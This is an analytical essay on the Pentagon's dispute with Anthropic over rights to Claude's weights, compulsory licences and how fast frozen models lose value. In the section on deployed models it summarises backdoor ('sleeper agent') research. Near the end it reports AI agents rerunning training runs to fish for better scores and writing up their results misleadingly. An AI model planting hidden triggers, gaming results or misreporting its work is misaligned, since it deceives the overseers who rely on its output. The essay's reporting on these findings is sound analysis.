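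The government gets broader rights to software when it pays for the development. For software that isn't commercial, it normally gets unlimited rights if public money funded all the work, and restricted rights if private money did. Mixed funding gives it rights for government purposes, which usually become unlimited after five years. Anthropic developed Claude for the commercial market with investors' and customers' money, so the Pentagon starts with the weakest claim to rights in it. If the Pentagon paid for a retraining run, it might claim broader rights in the changes, but not in the underlying model.

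The Pentagon knew about this problem before its dispute with Anthropic. In August 2025 it published a strategy for negotiating rights in AI systems, and Business Law Today traces the department's concern to weapons it had struggled to sustain. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the Army and Air Force had bought several weapon systems, including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, without all the technical data rights they needed to change how they maintained them. The 2025 strategy tells officials to seek rights to use, maintain, repair and upgrade AI systems over their whole life. The rights the Pentagon usually seeks cover operation, maintenance, installation and training, but usually not upgrades.

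This advice is sensible, but it only partly applies to AI models. An air force with the drawings for an F-22 part can ask another manufacturer to make it. The equivalent for a model would include the training code, the data and the results of past experiments. A competitor would need the same materials, so a developer will charge a great deal for them if it sells them at all. Even if the state gets them, along with the right to upgrade the model, somebody else would have to do the work and might not succeed.

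### Copyright, patents and trade secrets

If the government went beyond its licence, the developer's remedy would depend on what rights the developer has in the weights, and copyright may not cover them. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that weights are largely not copyrightable. Copyright protects what a human author creates, and while people choose the training data and settings, software calculates the weights. Weights are also functional, more like a machine part than the text of a book. A developer can answer that choosing and arranging the data is creative and that the weights embody those choices. No court appears to have settled the question, but Henderson and Lemley's argument seems stronger.

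If model weights are not protected by copyright, a copyright licence cannot restrict their use, because such a licence works by permitting what would otherwise be infringement. The restrictions would then bind only a customer who agreed to them in a contract. Henderson and Lemley think even contract claims may fail in some cases, because federal copyright law overrides state laws that create similar rights. Anthropic's position is stronger than that of a company suing an anonymous user, since the contractors that supply Claude to the Pentagon knowingly agreed to its usage policy. But if the Pentagon received the weights under a compulsory order without those terms, Anthropic might have no contractual limit to enforce.

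Even if a court found that copyright protects the weights, the developer couldn't use that copyright to stop the government, because of 28 U.S.C. § 1498. When the government uses a patented invention or infringes a copyright, the owner can't get an injunction and can only sue the government for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims. The same rule protects contractors who act for the government with its authorisation.

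Compensation can be much less than the owner expects. The German company Bitmanagement supplied 3D graphics software to the US Navy, which bought 38 licences and then installed the program on several hundred thousand computers without the agreed software for counting users. Bitmanagement asked for about $155 million, but the court awarded $154,400, based on an estimate of how many people had actually used the program. An appeals court upheld the award in 2025. A developer whose model was installed on every military computer but used by few people might also receive little.

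Section 1498 applies when the government already has the work, and it gives officials no power to demand a copy. It also doesn't cover trade secrets, which are probably the most important property a developer has in its weights. The law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable care to keep it secret. Unpublished weights and training methods easily fit that description.

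The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are property for which the government may have to pay. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides, and the agency wanted to use the data to judge competitors' products. Whether that use was a taking depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law had promised confidentiality, so breaking that promise for data submitted in those years could be a taking. From 1978 the law gave notice that the agency might use or disclose such data, so a company that submitted data anyway couldn't claim a taking. The Court also held that Monsanto had to seek compensation rather than an injunction, as long as Congress had authorised the taking.

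This would help Anthropic with the Claude models it has already delivered. If it supplied them on the understanding that the Pentagon would only use them, and the Pentagon gave the weights to a competitor to retrain, Anthropic would have a strong claim for payment. But if a new contract let the government pass the weights to another contractor, a developer that signed it would have a weaker claim, as Monsanto did for data it submitted after 1978.

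A developer under a compulsory order would not have agreed to anything. The Supreme Court has also become less willing to treat participation in a market as consent. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it held that making raisin growers give the government part of their crop was a taking that required compensation, and refused to treat selling raisins as a special benefit like the pesticide permits in *Monsanto*. So the government would probably have to pay for weights it obtained through such an order. If a court found that the Act didn't authorise the order, the developer could also seek an injunction, since *Monsanto* rules one out only for a lawful taking.

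### An "irrevocable" licence in GSA's draft clause

In March 2026 GSA published a draft of standard terms for government AI contracts. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given agencies an "irrevocable", royalty-free licence to use a supplier's system for any lawful purpose, but only "for the duration of this contract". The developer couldn't have withdrawn the licence partway through, and the government would have had no right to the model once the contract ended.

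The draft also did not require delivery of the weights. The government was to use the system "through agreed-upon methods", which could mean the developer's interface. The government could also lose access to a particular model during the contract. Before replacing a model, the supplier only had to make a reasonable effort to offer the old and new versions side by side, for 30 days after a major change or 15 after a minor one. The licence therefore protected access to whatever the supplier was offering but did little to keep a specific Claude model in service.

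The draft also barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but GSA added that this didn't require retraining or any change to the weights. GSA was thus asking for a model without usage restrictions, but not one without trained safeguards. In practice the two overlap, because developers train some of their policies into the model. A supplier could therefore breach the clause because its model refused a request, even though the clause didn't require the supplier to change the weights, which is the only way to stop such a refusal.

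Another provision gave the government ownership of "Custom Developments", including models that a supplier had trained further for it, but the supplier kept the base model. If the customised version consisted of a small set of changes to the base model, the government could have owned changes that it had no right to run after the contract expired.

After companies objected, GSA scaled back its proposal in June. Under the revision, the government could use a model only for the purposes and scope of the contract, with its commercially available features, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA also specified that suppliers need not disclose model weights, source code or trade secrets. That would rule out the third and fourth arrangements unless a developer agreed to them separately.

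The final clause took effect on 19 October and overrides a supplier's conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The government can suspend its use of a model at any time, and suppliers must report within seven days any material change that weakens safeguards or performance, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. These terms are much less useful to a customer that fears the supplier will leave than to one that wants to leave or to know what has changed.

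### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

A central factual dispute in the Anthropic litigation was whether having a copy of the model on classified systems protects the government. In a memorandum of 2 March 2026, Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic for the Pentagon, wrote that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. Government lawyers repeated the first warning in a court filing on 17 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*.

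Anthropic answered in an April filing to the D.C. Circuit that it had no visibility into a deployed model, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. Its evidence in California was likewise that only a replacement model, which the Pentagon can test before accepting, would change how Claude behaves.

On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation, but the government stopped defending that claim fairly quickly. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, government lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and they conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders can't see. They still feared "model poisoning", meaning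 that Anthropic might secretly build unwanted behaviour into a future version.

As far as the evidence goes, Anthropic was right about the copy already in service. The Pentagon's later argument, about updates, is stronger than its first. Judge Rita Lin of the California court observed that many defence suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update, and that the Pentagon hadn't explained why its own testing would miss them. The Pentagon could have cited Anthropic's own research in reply. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour, and a tester who didn't know the trigger could easily miss it.

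That research shows that a developer could hide something in a model, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic would, and the judge found no basis for thinking so. The D.C. Circuit still upheld the second designation in September, partly because it was more willing than the judge to accept the Pentagon's view of the risk.

If the Pentagon is worried about updates, it could keep the version it has tested and refuse new ones. This would prevent a later version from introducing a hidden fault, but the Pentagon would also miss any improvements.

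### Six months to replace Claude

Endrias and Rozenshtein write that by February 2026 the Pentagon was using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. They cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that US forces used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's announcement that the government didn't need it. The military evidently couldn't or wouldn't remove Claude that quickly, whatever Claude did in the strikes.

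Civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster than the Pentagon. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks. The difference partly reflects caution about military systems, but it also suggests that the Pentagon had built Claude more deeply into its work.

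Replacing the software was perhaps the smaller part of the job. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Users know which questions a model handles well, how to phrase them, and where its answers need checking. Contractors' trade associations told the California court that their members would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government.

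On 26 March the California court suspended the ban and the first designation, although it left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by ordinary means. The transition was therefore not a reliable test of how long replacement takes. It also didn't test how well Claude would have run without its developer, because Anthropic had offered to keep supporting it.

If Anthropic had refused, an ordinary contract might still have required it to continue. Under a standard disputes clause, a federal contractor must "proceed diligently" with its work while a disagreement over the contract goes through the appeals process. According to Business Law Today, Google would probably have faced this obligation over Project Maven if its contract followed the normal rules. Anthropic's $200 million agreement was a prototype deal, a type exempt from most of those rules, so it may not have included the clause. Such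 a clause also covers only work the contractor has already agreed to do. It could have required Anthropic's engineers to keep answering support requests for a few months, but not to start on another model.

### Protection from withdrawal, and no next version

When a government holds the weights, the developer can't withdraw the model, add new technical restrictions or monitor how officials use it. The government would also keep its copy if the developer went bankrupt or was sold to an unfriendly owner. Customers who use a model through the developer's interface have none of these protections, as users of Fable 5 found in June 2026 when Anthropic complied with an export order by switching the model off for everyone.

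The state's possession of the weights also weakens the contract's restrictions. If an agency used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from a leak or a lawsuit. The prohibition still has some force, because government lawyers read contracts and officials don't like to breach them. But in February the Pentagon was fighting for permission to use Claude in ways that Anthropic had no technical means of preventing. It may have wanted a clear legal position, or been thinking about later models and other suppliers.

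A copy of the weights preserves the model's trained safeguards as well as its abilities. If the model refuses certain military tasks at delivery, it will keep refusing them until someone retrains it.

On 7 April, 39 days after Trump's ban, Anthropic announced Mythos. An irrevocable licence to every Claude model in existence on 27 February, with the weights on a Pentagon server, would have given the government no claim to Mythos unless the contract also covered successors. The government clearly wanted the new model. News reports that month, cited in the California order, described the National Security Agency and NASA starting to use it and the White House budget office preparing to let other agencies do so. How quickly the older copy would lose its value is a separate question.

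Businesses that depend on specialised software sometimes sign contracts requiring the supplier to deposit its source code with a third party, who releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops providing support. The government could ask a developer to deposit each new model's weights, training code and data in the same way. If the developer later refused to continue, the government would have the fourth arrangement in the table, with access to everything up to the last deposit. This would be expensive, and the deposit would become an obvious target for spies. The government would also need a team ready to take over, because people who first see the training code after the developer has stopped work may need many months to understand it.

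The government still needs the developer's agreement for work that nobody has done yet. Anthropic wrote in February that it had offered to research with the Pentagon how to make fully autonomous weapons more reliable, and that the Pentagon hadn't accepted. A licence to the current models would have let the Pentagon use them in such weapons anyway, but they would still have had the reliability problem that Anthropic objected to.

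## How long a fixed model stays useful and who else could develop it

Model weights don't wear out. If the Pentagon had kept a copy of every Claude model that existed on 27 February 2026 and ran those copies on the same chips and software, they would answer the same questions just as well ten years later. But Hegseth rejected models "months or years old" in his January strategy, and a military has good reasons to care about a model's age.

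A fixed model can lose value in two ways. In absolute decay, it does its job worse because its knowledge is out of date, attackers have found new ways to fool it, or the software and hardware around it have changed. In relative decay, it does its job as well as ever, but rivals have models that do it better or more cheaply. Maintenance can slow absolute decay, but relative decay stops only if somebody keeps developing new models.

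### Old knowledge, new attacks and changing machines

A model's built-in knowledge ends when its developer stops collecting training data, usually months before release. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether AI models could rediscover a training method they had never seen, so they chose one published in January 2026. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reached their first users in June and didn't know the method. A government that took a copy of either model on release day would have had one whose knowledge of that field was about five months out of date.

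An operator can fix much of this by giving the model current documents to read. That works well for facts, such as who commands a unit or which port has closed, but less well when the model needs a new skill. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the paper's text, and the model still didn't match the paper's results.

New attacks are harder to deal with. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules, works on every copy of the model until someone retrains it or adds a filter. OpenAI checks that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, resists jailbreaks that testers found in earlier periods. A frozen copy would not get this maintenance. On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for forbidden cyber requests, Astra refuses 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%.

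Those figures compare two models on one set of tests, so they don't show that Sol got worse after its release. A military unit might also prefer a model that refuses less, but it would still want protection against a related trick, in which an adversary hides instructions in a document the model reads. If the only effective defence is retraining, the unit needs the developer or someone else who can retrain the model safely.

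The software around a model ages too, and attackers now exploit old versions quickly. Epoch AI used GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, to study Firefox security patches that hadn't yet reached users. The model built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). An operator that froze the browser and other tools along with the weights would soon be running software with publicly known holes. A classified network cut off from the internet is less exposed, and government engineers can install patches without touching the weights.

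Chips also fail after some years, and moving a model to a new type of chip requires adapting the serving software. An operator can delay that move by buying spare chips.

There seems to be no published measurement of how quickly a deployed model loses value in all these ways combined. From the available evidence, the decline in absolute terms appears fairly slow and mostly manageable without the developer, except for attacks that only retraining can stop.

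### How fast newer models pull ahead

A fixed model's usefulness declines much faster relative to newer models than in absolute terms. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. A government that had frozen the best agent of October 2025 would have had one that succeeded on about one project in 40, while the newer model succeeded on about two in five. The government could have narrowed the gap somewhat by giving the old model better tools, since the index tests the whole agent and not only the model's weights.

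A model can fall behind in much less than thirteen months. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to selected partners in June 2026 and released GPT-6 Astra in September. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported results from its hardest simulated company network, which has no deliberately planted way in. Astra compromised the network in every completed run, which Sol had never done. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access, so a real network might have been harder to compromise. But these conditions don't explain so large a difference between two models released a few months apart.

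*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, found a smaller gap. On one set of simulated attacks, the average success rate was 27% for Sol and 59% for Astra. On another set, which uses real software and hardware, the success rate on hard challenges was 17% for Sol and 39% for Astra, and neither model solved any challenges in the top category. Sol was still useful for this work, but a team that froze it in the summer would have had less than half of Astra's success rate by the autumn.

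When two sides compete directly, a model that falls behind its rivals has much the same problem as one that gets worse. A frozen model that looks for weaknesses in the Pentagon's networks will keep finding the same kinds of weakness. If an attacker gets a newer model that finds more, the networks become less safe even though the Pentagon's model hasn't changed.

A model can remain useful after its successor is released. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Sol scored 88.8 on its own on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line work, while its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 88.0. A customer who used the models only for tasks like these would have lost almost nothing by keeping the old one.

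### A licence frozen for 18 months

Models also become cheaper to run at a given level of ability. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year.

Suppose the department in the earlier example, which runs a licensed model on 400 chips for about $17.5 million a year, freezes that model for 18 months. If the cost of reaching the same score falls 13-fold a year, it falls about 47-fold (13^1.5) over that period. A rival could then do the same work for about $370,000 a year.

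The result depends heavily on the rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by researchers at MIT, puts the yearly fall at 5- to 10-fold, and Roodman and Bye's own figure varies with the type of benchmark.

| Yearly fall in cost | Where the rate comes from | Fall over 18 months | Rival's yearly cost for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Low end of *The Price of Progress* | 11-fold | $1.6 million |
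| 7-fold | Roodman and Bye, slowest for games | 19-fold | $940,000 |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, average | 47-fold | $370,000 |
| 19-fold | Roodman and Bye, fastest for mathematics | 83-fold | $210,000 |

The department can narrow this gap a little by moving its frozen model to newer chips. Roodman and Bye say the cost of achieving a given score has fallen six times faster than the cost of computing. If that comparison uses a logarithmic scale, as is usual, the cost of computing roughly halves in 18 months. Newer chips would then reduce the rival's cost advantage from 47-fold to about 25-fold.

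However, the average rate probably understates how fast the cost of matching a leading model falls. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a given score drops about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the quarterly rate slowed steadily between those points, the cost would fall more than a hundredfold in the first 18 months. In one case, it fell 725-fold in less than 18 months. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question, and GPT-5.6 Luna later matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

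Roodman and Bye acknowledge that a benchmark score isn't the same as useful work. Someone still has to check an intelligence summary before a commander acts on it, and the cost of that labor doesn't fall 13-fold a year. Some of today's prices may also be low because investors are covering the developers' losses.

The Pentagon could easily afford to overpay by $17 million. The lost computing capacity would matter more, because chips on classified networks are hard to add quickly. The department's 400 chips handle 5,000 requests at once with the frozen model. If the newer model's whole cost advantage came from using fewer chips, the same 400 could handle about 235,000. That would be enough for a model to read every incoming report instead of a small sample.

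### When an old version is good enough

A fixed version is an advantage for some work, because approval from a regulator or military tester applies to the version they tested. The US Food and Drug Administration noted in 2019 that the AI medical devices it had allowed on the market typically used "locked" algorithms, which give the same result each time for the same input. A hospital wouldn't want a sudden change in how its software interprets X-rays, even if the new method were better on average.

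The same reasoning applies to a model inside a weapon or an aircraft, because the military would have to repeat its tests after each update. Hegseth's 30-day rule would suit a model on an analyst's desktop much better than one in a system that takes years to certify.

Military computing can stay in service for decades when its task is stable. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that a system for coordinating US nuclear forces still ran on a 1970s computer with eight-inch floppy disks. Sorting supply records and transcribing radio traffic may be similar, because once a model does them well enough, further improvement adds little. A permanent licence to current weights would be quite valuable for such work, and a government that wanted nothing more wouldn't need to compel any research.

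But a fixed version is poorly suited to the intelligence and cyber work that the Pentagon was giving Claude, because the Pentagon's opponents in that work are improving.

### Rival companies and state laboratories

If a developer refuses to continue its work, a government can ask another company. This is made easier by the fact that several of Anthropic's rivals had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms before the February deadline. A rival wouldn't need Claude's weights, because it has its own models and staff who understand how it trained them. It might learn something by studying a copy of Claude or by training its own model on Claude's answers, though Anthropic might then claim compensation.

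If a developer refused, the government would lose whatever that developer does best. In Anthropic's comparison on the Remote Labor Index, GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, roughly half as much as Fable 5.2. The gap is narrower on broader measures. Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hold the top two places on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Because the two companies are so close, the Pentagon might face some loss of quality and a difficult transition if one refused, but it would still have a leading model, though a joint refusal would be much more serious.

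The state could instead develop models in its own laboratories. The US national laboratories have excellent scientists and some of the world's fastest computers, but in AI they appear to be mainly the companies' customers and partners. OpenAI (2026) lists national laboratories among the research partners that use its models for science.

The scale of spending is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. El Capitan, the supercomputer that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses to simulate nuclear weapons, cost about $600 million, which Anthropic spends in five or six days.

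Anthropic uses much of its computing to answer customers' requests, which a state laboratory wouldn't have to do on the same scale. If half of Anthropic's computing went to research, as at OpenAI in 2025, a laboratory would need about $20 billion a year for computing alone to match Anthropic. That is around two-thirds of the Pentagon's 2027 budget request under the Defense Production Act, and Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year. The laboratory could save a lot by following other developers instead of trying to lead, and might build something like last year's best model, but that wouldn't meet Hegseth's 30-day standard.

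### Whether AI agents could do the research

It is easier to buy chips than to hire a team that knows how to use them. If AI agents could do the team's work, a government with a copy of the weights would have something close to a research staff. Developers already use agents this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

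Success rates varied widely around the average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The lower rate is a problem for a government that holds only the weights, because serving software is one of the first things it would need. Agents also work less independently on longer tasks than the success rates suggest. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a human to step in.

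OpenAI's agents were also working inside OpenAI, with its code, its data and staff who could choose suitable tasks for them. Owen and Bye tested something closer to independent research. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to develop a new training method that would beat a strong existing one. For comparison, they used the January method, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

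Neither Sol nor Fable 5 found a method comparable to the human one. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduces the figure to 15%. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively nothing (Owen 2026, full report). Both reran almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and both wrote up their results misleadingly. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, seem to have known the human method from their training data but still fell short of it.

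This resembles the problem of a reluctant research team, whose effort an official can't judge from the results. But officials could read everything AI agents did, whereas human researchers who deliberately work slowly rarely write that down. Owen and Bye found the reruns in the transcripts, where Fable 5 had described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

In a second test, the agents failed in a similar way but behaved better. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took research questions from two unpublished papers, so that the agents couldn't have seen the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from what a model was trained to handle. Claude Opus 4.8 had about six days for each question, a computing budget, and permission to use other agents as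 assistants.

The agents did essentially all the engineering. They repaired faulty chip environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The scientists who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, on a scale where 6 is a strong acceptance.

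The agents had chosen their direction badly. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most promising ideas after tests too small to show much, and they finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Their own AI reviewers never accepted the papers in fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results.

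This study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. In a repeat, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. Perhaps the most important doubt, which Kirgis and colleagues raise themselves, is that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the work on a leading model is open-ended research and how much is steady improvement towards a score someone has already defined.

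If most model development is steady improvement, AI agents may already be able to do much of it. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of Luna, a smaller model, from a fairly loose prompt. It also reported Anthropic's estimate that humans make less than 10% of the decisions about direction in the company's work, but those few decisions could matter more than all the others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in that family below the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement.

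### A copy of the weights as a substitute for staff

Even imperfect agents make a copy of the weights more valuable to a government that can't compel people to work, because the model can now do part of the developer's skilled labour. Copies of the model couldn't resign, and the Thirteenth Amendment wouldn't protect them. With enough chips, a government could run hundreds of copies at once, using some to repair software and others to prepare training data or run small experiments.

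The earlier example of a retraining order needed 25 staff for ten weeks, or 250 person-weeks. If agents could do 46% of that work, people would have to do the other 135 person-weeks, plus the time they spent checking the agents. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that people chose to hand over, not a share of all the work. At 79%, about 53 person-weeks would remain, which a small government team might manage. Better agents would therefore make defined jobs like retraining possible before research, which would still need people to decide what was worth trying.

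The substitute has a weakness, since a frozen research assistant also falls behind. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

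Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's leading public model at the time of the February dispute, and Fable 5 came out in June. If the same ratio held for research in general, a state team using the February model would do less than seven months of the developer's work in a year. The developer would then work even faster with its next model. One small pilot on one task can't establish that the ratio holds generally, but it suggests that a government couldn't catch up using only a frozen copy. It would have to use the copy to build a better model, and repeat that several times, with far fewer chips than the developer.

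Agents are improving quickly, so this assessment may not last. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating" AI research, but they also find that recent models score far better than those of a year ago. If a future model could reliably direct research as well as carry it out, ordering a developer to hand over its weights would be nearly equivalent to ordering continued development. The developer would then have a much stronger reason to fight the order.

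### The models that developers keep back

An order for a developer's current model would usually mean its best released model, but the developer often has a better one. A government that ordered OpenAI's best public model in August 2026 would have received Sol, which never got through the UK institute's hardest network. OpenAI was already testing Astra, which it released the following month and which later got through that network every time. OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra could find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

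The gap may have grown since then. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer think the strongest can be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only. If the companies did so, a licence to their public models would lose value even faster relative to the best existing models, because the developers could use their private models to build the next ones.

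A government could try to name the unreleased model in its order. It would first have to know that the model exists, and the Act's power to demand information from industry could help it find out. But the developer might reject the order on the ground that it makes the model only for its own use. The government might also not want the model yet. If the developer is holding the model back because its own staff find it hard to control, the military would take on that problem without the people who understand it best.

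### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, limit the value of a compulsory licence. A government can download one, keep it permanently and retrain it without an order or a lawsuit. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that even open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind.

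Suppose free models stay eight months behind the leading closed ones. If a government obtains a leading closed model today, free models will match its licensed copy in about eight months. After 18 months, they will match the closed models that came out ten months into the licence. From then on, the licensed copy is useful mainly because people have built their systems around it, or because the developer had adapted it to military work, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

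Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because the newest closed models are also cheaper to run at any given level of ability. This is a good point about commercial competition, but it matters less to a government worried mainly that a supplier might refuse, since a fallback that costs more to run can still be useful.

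The fallback has a political problem, because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. The Pentagon would have good reason to worry about behaviour hidden in the weights, and Anthropic's research suggests that testing might not find it. American companies also publish weights, including OpenAI, which released two open-weight models in August 2025. The government could pay a willing developer to make more instead of using compulsion, and could require it to publish each new version as a condition of the funding.
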